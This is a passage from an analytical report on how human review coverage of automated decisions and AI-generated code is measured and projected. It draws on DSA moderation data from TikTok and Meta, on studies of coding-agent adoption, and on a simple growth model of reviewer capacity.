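TikTok has also changed its definition of an error. In its first DSA report, for September 2023, TikTok counted a removal as an error if the video or advertisement was reinstated after an appeal, and reported an error rate of about 6%. In the next report, the rate was 1.4%. TikTok now counted any overturned decision as an error, but it had also added restrictions, such as keeping a video out of the recommendation feed, to the decisions it assessed.

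That addition may explain much of the drop. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok removed about 13 million items and restricted another 61 million. It reversed 945,095 decisions to remove videos and advertisements or to limit access to livestreaming. That is about 7% of the removals but 1.3% of removals and restrictions combined, which is close to the published error rate. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the reversals include decisions by people and some from the previous quarter. But adding 61 million restrictions while leaving out appeals against them would lower the measured error rate of almost any system.

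The same gap appears a year later. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), published in February, gives an accuracy rate of 99.1% for TikTok's automated moderation in the second half of 2024. Yet The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025) reports that TikTok reinstated almost 1.5 million items after users objected. That is nearly 7% of the number it removed.

The reliability of the 2.5 million estimate therefore depends on how TikTok "confirmed" the 97.6%. If moderators rechecked a random sample, it is a fair estimate of wrongful removals, subject to the moderators' own mistakes. If TikTok treated every decision as correct unless somebody overturned it, the true number is probably higher, because many people don't bother to appeal when a comment is deleted. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8% of those it removed.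 That figure covers removals by people as well as software, but it is a reason to doubt that only 2.4% of automated video removals are wrong.

### Appeals and reversals

Users across the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Clearly, the right to appeal is useful and moderation produces many mistakes.

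The 30% covers only decisions that people chose to appeal, so it is not the error rate of all moderation decisions. Eight social media platforms sent 630 million decisions to the EU database in the second half of 2025. The 50 million reversals, which cover two years and more platforms, equal about 8% of that number, so reversals must be far below 30% of all decisions over the two years. Reversals also exclude mistakes that nobody appeals.

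Appeals also provide much less information about harmful content that stays up. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok received 1.59 million appeals from people whose content or livestreaming it had restricted, and reversed 945,095 decisions, equal to about 59% of those appeals. It received only 221,090 appeals from people who had reported someone else's content, and removed 12,976 items as a result, equal to about 6%. Some reports may have been unfounded, but people also have a stronger reason to appeal, and to explain their case well, when their own video is removed than when they reported someone else's.

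Independent settlement bodies review an even smaller and less typical group of cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, has found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases and describes the problems as striking and recurring. These cases can show which kinds of mistake a platform keeps making, but not how common those mistakes are. Only 173 TikTok disputes reached a settlement body in the second half of 2024, out of tens of millions of decisions.

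The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to make one. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's methods for challenging decisions don't comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A platform that makes appeals difficult will have fewer reversals, even if its software makes as many mistakes.

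A reversal does not always mean that a person reviewed the decision, either. TikTok says it "may" send appeals to moderators, so counting appealed decisions toward human coverage requires knowing how many of them a person examined.

### The EU database

The database records individual decisions, so researchers can examine automation without relying on each company's summary. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million decisions that eight platforms made between September 2023 and January 2024. TikTok accounted for 54% of them. The platforms made most of the decisions automatically and applied 99% of them uniformly across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area.

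Papaevangelou and Votta found that automation was associated with faster decisions. TikTok relied more on people to detect and decide on content it restricted specifically in France, and the median delay for that content was over 30 days. At YouTube, delays sometimes exceeded 100 days and increased sharply when people were involved.

These differences overstate how much time automation saves on a given case. If TikTok's software removes the obvious violations and human reviewers get the rest, the human-reviewed cases will take longer even if the reviewers work quickly. Some harmful posts also stay up for weeks before anyone reports them, and the total includes that delay. A fair comparison would give software and people the same cases at the same time.

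The database has few details that would help separate these effects. It doesn't link a decision to the post it concerns, and none of the eight platforms recorded the post's language. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the entries are true. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found many inconsistencies between the database and platforms' own reports on automation. Papaevangelou and Votta note, for example, that X sent the database 466,000 records for a period in which it reported more than two million actions.

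The common template has not solved this. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues compared the actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules, which should be the same in both sources:

| Platform | In its own report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
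| YouTube, without advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.2 million |

TikTok's two figures differ by almost 90 million actions. TikTok also reported more than twice as many actions as the 112 million removals it announced, presumably because it restricted many items without removing them. The 93.8% therefore applies to fewer than half of TikTok's actions.

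Entries about automation are even harder to use for measuring coverage. TikTok marks 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram mark none that way, although they describe extensive automated moderation in their reports. X records nearly all its decisions as manual and as made on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Pinterest marks 99% of its decisions in the database as partially automated, but according to its report, software alone made a very high share of decisions.

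Counting every decision in these entries not marked "fully automated" as human-reviewed would put Facebook's coverage at 100% and TikTok's at 9%. The gap would mostly reflect how the companies fill in the form. "Partially automated" could mean that a person studied a post the software had flagged, or that a person wrote a rule and the software applied it. To be useful for measuring coverage, the database would need a separate field for whether a person looked at the item before the decision.

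On December 2, 2026, the European Commission met the platforms to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the reports and the database. Participants committed to publishing the most accurate data possible.

### Meta's switch to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been replacing human reviewers with large language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises a June Financial Times report that AI was doing about half of the company's content review tasks and that Meta wanted to raise this to 90% by the end of the year. Both figures are shares of tasks, although the headline refers to staff.

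These figures also shouldn't be read as shares of all moderation decisions, since Meta was already using older AI systems to enforce its rules. The percentage of tasks replaced matters less than the number of decisions that people still review. Suppose a platform makes 100 million decisions and used to send 10 million of them to people for review. Human coverage falls from 10% to 5% if language models take over half of those reviews, and to 1% if they take over 90%.

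In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess. They said the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users have more trouble getting mistakes fixed.

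Meta rejects the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional. It says that in its latest tests, the new systems enforced its rules with 13% fewer mistakes on average than people and found 10% more real violations. That would be a meaningful improvement. If people wrongly removed 100 of every 1,000 posts, the AI would wrongly remove 87.

Both accounts can be true, because an average can improve while results in some languages get worse, and most posts in a test may be in languages that the models handle well. Meta's figures are also relative, so they don't give the error rate of either people or AI. If cheaper review led Meta to make over 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes would rise even with an error rate 13% lower.

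The employees describe cases and working conditions, but their accounts can't establish an error rate, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may notice the system's failures more than its successes. To settle the disagreement, Meta could publish error rates for both the automated system and human reviewers on randomly chosen posts, broken down by language and type of violation.

### Whether less human review is justified

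Automation has a clear advantage when speed matters. Software can remove a video of an attack before anyone has watched it, which is better than a perfect human judgement the next day. It can also recognise thousands of copies of a banned video and treat them all the same, whereas moderators may disagree about them. Platforms that receive billions of uploads cannot realistically have people review everything.

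Automated moderation also spares people some very unpleasant work. TikTok says better software reduces the number of distressing videos that moderators have to watch. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta long outsourced moderation to poorly paid workers in Kenya, who had to look at some of the worst material online. Cutting such jobs may be good for people's health, although it hurts those who needed the income. Having fewer moderators doesn't help those who remain if software takes all the easy cases and leaves them with only the disturbing ones.

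Consistency is a limited advantage, because a decision applied across Europe can still be wrong. Software that misinterprets a slang word will do so every time, while different moderators might make different mistakes. Papaevangelou and Votta warn that automation can miss important context and that models have little training data for some languages.

In late 2023, TikTok had 2,334 moderators for English but seven for Estonian, nine for Lithuanian and ten for Latvian. If it had cut every language team by 41%, the same proportion as its total staff, four people would now cover Estonian. Its published error rates for automated moderation in late 2023 ranged from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. A low rate in a small country may mean that the software works well there, or that nobody is finding its mistakes.

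The need for human reviewers also varies by topic. In the same quarter of 2023, software made 68% of removals under TikTok's rules on mental and behavioural health, but less than 1% under its rules on youth safety. An overall automated share of 94% would be much less worrying if most of those removals were of spam comments than if software had taken over the decisions that TikTok used to leave to people. An up-to-date breakdown by topic and type of content would be more informative than the total.

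Automating the clearest removals therefore seems justified, even at 6% coverage. The case is much weaker for satire, harassment and news footage of violence, where whether a post breaks the rules depends on context. It is also weak for languages in which nobody has measured the software's errors. If a platform also cuts the staff who handle appeals, the software's mistakes will last longer.

Platforms could check automated removals without rehiring thousands of moderators. Suppose TikTok had people recheck 10,000 random automated removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages every six months. At three minutes per removal, this would take 12,000 hours. That is full-time work for about 13 people, or 0.3% of its current EU moderators. At an error rate of 2.4%, the margin of error for each language would be about 0.3 percentage points. Content that stays up would need a separate sample,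 weighted by views and risk as Pinterest's is.

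## Projecting coverage as AI output grows

If TikTok's removals grew tenfold, keeping human coverage at 6% would take about ten times as many reviewers. Anyone who promises a coverage percentage therefore needs to know how fast output is growing and whether reviewer capacity can grow as fast.

### The growth model

Let V be the number of outputs a week and K the reviewer capacity, meaning the number of reviews the available people can do in a week at a stated time per review. If the team reviews as much as it can:

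Coverage = min(1, K/V)

If output grows exponentially at rate g and review capacity grows exponentially at a slower rate c, coverage halves every ln 2/(g − c) units of time once output exceeds capacity.

Both rates have to be continuous, so growth of 50% a year counts as ln 1.5, or 0.41. Output that doubles every six months quadruples in a year, so g is ln 4, or 1.39. If capacity stays the same, coverage halves every six months. If capacity grows by 50% a year, the halving time is 0.69/(1.39 − 0.41) = 0.71 years, or about eight and a half months.

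Take ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews of 15 minutes. They can do 1,200 reviews a week. Output starts at 1,000 a week and doubles every six months, so their spare capacity lasts about seven weeks:

| Time | Outputs a week | Coverage at 15 minutes per review | Time per review if people review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100% | 15 minutes |
| 6 months | 2,000 | 60% | 9 minutes |
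| 1 year | 4,000 | 30% | 4.5 minutes |
| 18 months | 8,000 | 15% | 2.3 minutes |
| 2 years | 16,000 | 7.5% | 1.1 minutes |

If reviewers keep spending 15 minutes on each output they check, 14,800 outputs a week will go out unreviewed by the end of the second year, even though the team works as hard as it did in the first.

Doubling every six months is fast but plausible. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 is equivalent to doubling every seven or eight months. Most organisations are probably slower. In the LeadDev survey reported by Kerner, half of respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools.

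Projected coverage depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. With the same ten reviewers, coverage after two years is 30% if output doubles every year and 1.9% if it doubles every four months. A team should estimate the growth rate from several months of its own logs and publish a range.

The model also shows when coverage will fall to a minimum that the team has set. With a halving time of T, coverage reaches a minimum of m after T × log₂(K/(V × m)), using today's K and V. For the ten reviewers, coverage reaches a minimum of 20% after 6 × log₂(1,200/200), or about 15.5 months.

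### Skipped, shortened and queued reviews

When output exceeds review capacity, the gap can show in three ways. Reviewers can let some outputs go out unreviewed. They can shorten their reviews, which keeps nominal coverage at 100% while effective coverage falls. Or the organisation can hold outputs until someone has reviewed them, and a queue builds up.

Queuing keeps the standard of review high, but the wait soon becomes impractically long. If the ten reviewers spent 15 minutes on every output, about 51,000 outputs would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait 42 weeks for review. After two years, the wait would be seven years. Long before that, people would ask the AI system for less, throw away old work, or start to skip some outputs and skim others.

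Choosing between skipping and shortening depends on how the detection rate changes with time. If errors are spread evenly and there is more output than people can review, the team catches the most errors at the review length with the highest detection rate per minute. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors in 15 minutes, 30% in 4.5 minutes and 2% in 1.1 minutes, when they barely get past the title:

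| Review length | Errors caught after 1 year | Errors caught after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18% (30% coverage) | 4.5% (7.5% coverage) |
| 4.5 minutes | 30% (100% coverage) | 7.5% (25% coverage) |
| 1.1 minutes | – | 2% (100% coverage) |

In this example, the team should shorten its reviews during the first year and then start skipping some outputs, because reviews much shorter than 4.5 minutes are nearly worthless. Real teams don't know these detection rates in advance, but they can measure them by planting errors and giving reviewers different amounts of time.

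### Finding the gap in the records

Weekly counts can show how much of the gap takes each form. Suppose that after a year the AI system produces 4,000 outputs in a week. People review and release 2,000 of them, release 800 without review and leave 1,200 in the queue. Proper reviews would have covered only 1,200, so the gap is 2,800:

- 800 come from shortened reviews, since people did 2,000 reviews in the time for 1,200, or nine minutes each.
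- 800 are skipped.
- 1,200 are queued.

The team could report that it reviewed 71% of what it released (2,000 of 2,800), although people reviewed only half of what the system produced.

If only one of the three is happening, the records should look like this:

| Measure | Skipped | Shortened | Queued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of released outputs with a review | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Active minutes per review, for outputs of the same size | Steady | Fall | Steady |
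| Wait before a reviewer first opens an output | Steady | Steady | Rises |
| Outputs released as a share of outputs produced | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Share of planted errors caught in reviewed outputs | Steady | Falls | Steady |

Many teams track only the total time from opening a pull request to merging it, which mixes waiting with reading. In his study of Bashi AI, Manji splits this total into the time from opening to the first approval by someone else and the time from the last approval to the merge. He notes that a pull request may be open before it is ready for review, so the first interval can include time spent writing the code. To measure the wait for review separately, a team needs to record when the work was ready, when a reviewer first opened it and when the reviewer decided. The time between the reviewer first opening the work and deciding can include days when the author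 was revising it, so it can't replace active minutes of review.

Some aspects of review are easier to ask about than to log, so Manji privately asked his two engineers whether they read every changed line of agents' pull requests and whether reviewing them took as much effort as reviewing a colleague's.

Waits usually start to lengthen before capacity runs out, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 15 minutes, the average wait is one hour when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, two and a quarter hours at 90% and nearly five hours at 95%. A wait that rises and then levels off suggests that reviewers are busier but still keeping up. If it keeps rising week after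 week, output probably exceeds review capacity.

### What happened when firms adopted coding agents

The best evidence on how companies respond comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes in work at firms that had adopted agents with changes at firms that had not yet done so. This isolates the effect of agents only if work would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots delay some firms much longer than others, for reasons unrelated to their growth.

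They updated the paper on November 14, with 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports these changes after firms adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
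| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Reported bugs per developer | No significant change |

If these firms had been reviewing everything with no time to spare, 35.7% more pull requests would have cut coverage to 74% at constant review capacity. Instead, they moved people from writing code to reviewing it. The estimates imply roughly 6% more review labour per pull request and almost no change per line of code, which suggests that reviews were not widely shortened, though the calculation is rough.

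The longer wait suggests a queue. "Active review time" probably includes time when the reviewer was waiting for the author to make changes. It rose by 58.5% per pull request, and the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%. If it measured only hours of work, review labour would have more than doubled, but it rose by only 43.4%.

None of these figures shows how many changes firms merged without review, so firms may also have skipped review more often. Other evidence is mixed. Unreviewed merges rose in the Faros AI data that Osmani cites, while the share of agents' changes merged without review fell in the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied.

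Two days before his article on the study, Woodruff had written that most teams rubber-stamp code when they get too much of it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks reviewers are catching the extra faults, which would explain why agents produce more code of lower quality without a rise in bug reports. This is plausible, but Woodruff notes that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code. The company then required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

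The estimates have also changed quickly. The August 4 version covered 718 firms up to March 2026 and found that agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. It ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, which is below the November estimate of 13.7%. A French news report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, puts the August increase in review time at 49% and says requests for revisions nearly doubled. Agents may have improved between March and August, or the change in the sample may explain the difference. Either way, a team shouldn't use last year's estimate in a five-year projection without checking it.

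#### The projections to 2031

Chen and Stratton simulate software output over the next five years under two assumptions about the speed of review. If review stays at its current speed, output rises by 57.8% by 2031, an average of about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, an average of about 35% a year.

The difference shows how much output a firm could lose to slow review, and so how strongly managers may be tempted to cut review. Suppose a firm skipped reviews so that it could ship the larger amount of software, while reviewing only enough for the smaller amount. If output is proportional to the number of reviews, coverage would be 1.578/4.414, or about 36%. This is not one of Chen and Stratton's scenarios.

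Woodruff expects firms either to make review faster, through smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand code, or to make it look faster by approving more changes automatically, letting one model sign off on another's work, or setting a target for the time to merge. Approval times fall in both cases, so managers would have to measure how many errors reviewers still catch to tell real improvement from neglect.

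### Why much more code leads to few extra releases

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), explains how a human bottleneck can absorb most of a large gain. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier, before most of the tools existed. Developers who used autocomplete and both kinds of agent made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

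Their model treats software as a chain of six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each layer, people or AI tools have to turn the material from the layer below into something larger. If an AI tool produces an amount a at some layer and a developer spends time h reviewing it, the usable amount is:

min(a, φ × h)

Here φ is the amount of AI output a person can review per unit of time, which is the same limit as reviewer capacity. Once AI output a exceeds φ × h, producing more adds nothing until someone has time to review it. In the model, unreviewed AI work is useless, so the model doesn't account for organisations that skip review and use the work anyway. It fits organisations that require review better than those that don't.

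How much of a gain passes to the next layer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and extra code is worthless without extra human effort. Above one, enough code could make up for any shortage of effort. If the amount of material from the layer below grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the next layer grows by:

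(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ shows how much a layer depends on material from below. Demirer and colleagues found that a σ of 0.25 and a θ of 0.75 fit their results best. With those values, doubling the amount of code raises the next layer by 43%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 59%, because the formula approaches 4^(1/3), or 1.59.

They fitted the two values to autocomplete, since it helps only with writing lines. Starting from the measured increase in lines, the formula roughly reproduces the rest:

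| Layer | Measured increase with autocomplete | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point |
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

This is a good fit for such a simple model, but it is weak evidence about review because the human effort in the model also includes design, coordination and deciding when to release. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the estimates as suggestive. Most developers had no releases before adoption, so they dropped out of that comparison.

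Lack of demand may explain part of the pattern too. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Developers may have left some code unreleased because nobody wanted it, not for lack of time to review it.

Newer tools have moved the bottleneck. Agents that can open pull requests by themselves raised the number of pull requests by 72%, far more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. But a larger number of complete pull requests also leaves more work waiting for reviewers, which reduces review coverage. If φ became infinite, so that AI work needed no review, releases could grow without limit while human coverage fell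 to zero.

### Changes that delay the fall and changes that alter the trend

A one-off increase in capacity delays the fall in coverage but doesn't slow it. Multiplying capacity by k delays every later level of coverage by T × log₂k, where T is the time coverage takes to halve. For the ten reviewers, doubling the team gives a delay of six months.

To alter the trend, a team has to change a growth rate. If the time that each review needs also grows, at rate s, the halving time becomes ln 2/(g + s − c). The ten reviewers' options compare as follows:

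| Change | Coverage after 1 year | After 2 years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 7.5% | 6 months |
| Double the team once | 60% | 15% | 6 months |
| Cut reviews from 15 minutes to 5 once, with AI help | 90% | 22.5% | 6 months |
| Expand the team by 50% a year | 45% | 17% | 8.5 months |
| Halve review time every year, with AI help | 60% | 30% | 12 months |
| Outputs, and the time to review them, grow by 50% a year | 20% | 3.3% | 4.6 months |
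| Expand the team as fast as output | 100% | 100% | None |

The rows with AI help assume that people still catch as many errors in less time.

#### More reviewers

Matching output is expensive. To review everything for 15 minutes, the team would need 133 people after two years and about 8,500 after five.

Hiring may also take a while to raise capacity, because reviewers need to know the work. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that the real limit is how many people understand each part of a system, which a company can't increase quickly.

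Moving programmers from coding to review, as these firms did, avoids part of that delay, but a team can do it only until nobody is left to move. An engineer who spends 20 hours a week coding and six reviewing would have 4.3 times as much review time if she stopped coding. If output doubles every six months, that increase would keep up with it for about 13 months.

#### AI-assisted review

An AI tool can reduce the reviewer's work by summarising a change, running tests and pointing out suspicious lines. But if three of the 15 minutes of review require judgement that the tool can't speed up, it can increase review capacity at most fivefold, which delays the fall in coverage by at most 14 months.

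If the ten reviewers kept coverage at 100% only by working faster, they would eventually have no time to read the outputs. After five years, they would have about one second per output, slightly less than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial.

So far, AI review tools haven't removed the review bottleneck. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

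Monperrus would let agents review most changes without a person. That would shorten queues, which he considers especially necessary in open-source projects, where contributions wait for weeks and some projects die because their maintainers run out of time to review. He also expects faster feedback to help newcomers contribute. Their contributions would be welcome, but could increase the number of changes that still need a maintainer's approval. Replacing reviewers with agents also deliberately lowers human coverage.

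#### Larger outputs

Jellyfish found that pull requests written with AI help contain 18% more code on average. If review time rises in proportion, a one-time increase of this size makes coverage fall about six weeks sooner. A continuing increase, like the one in DX's data, is worse because it adds to the growth rate.

Pull request size also varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of those from the other groups it compared, and waited longer for a first review. The study couldn't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of the tasks people gave each agent. It also found that Copilot's pull requests take several human reviews each, so a projection that allows one review per output may overstate how many outputs reviewers can cover.

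Limiting the size of each change can make reviews easier, but an 800-line change split into eight still leaves 800 lines to read. Woodruff also suggests generating half as much code, which in the model has the same effect as doubling the team. This delays the fall in coverage by six months if output then resumes its growth, and prevents it only if people keep limiting what they ask for.

#### Risk tiers

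The ten reviewers could instead delay the decline in coverage of high-risk outputs by reviewing those first. If these are always 10% of the total, there are 100 a week at the start, and the team can review all of them until there are 1,200 a week, which takes about 21 and a half months. After that, coverage of the high-risk group also halves every six months, and it is down to 75% by the end of the second year.

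Risk tiers can change the projection if high-risk work grows more slowly than the rest. For example, an AI agent may write more and more code while the number of changes to the payment system depends mainly on how many payment methods the company offers. If high-risk outputs start at 100 a week and double only every two years, the team can review all of them for about seven years. After two years, it would review 200 high-risk outputs each week and 1,000 of the other 15,800. Total coverage would still be 7.5%, the same as without tiers, but every high-risk output would get a proper review.

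This works only if the definition of high risk stays the same. A busy team can keep coverage of the top tier at 100% by putting fewer outputs in it. The team should therefore publish the number of outputs in each tier along with the tier's coverage.
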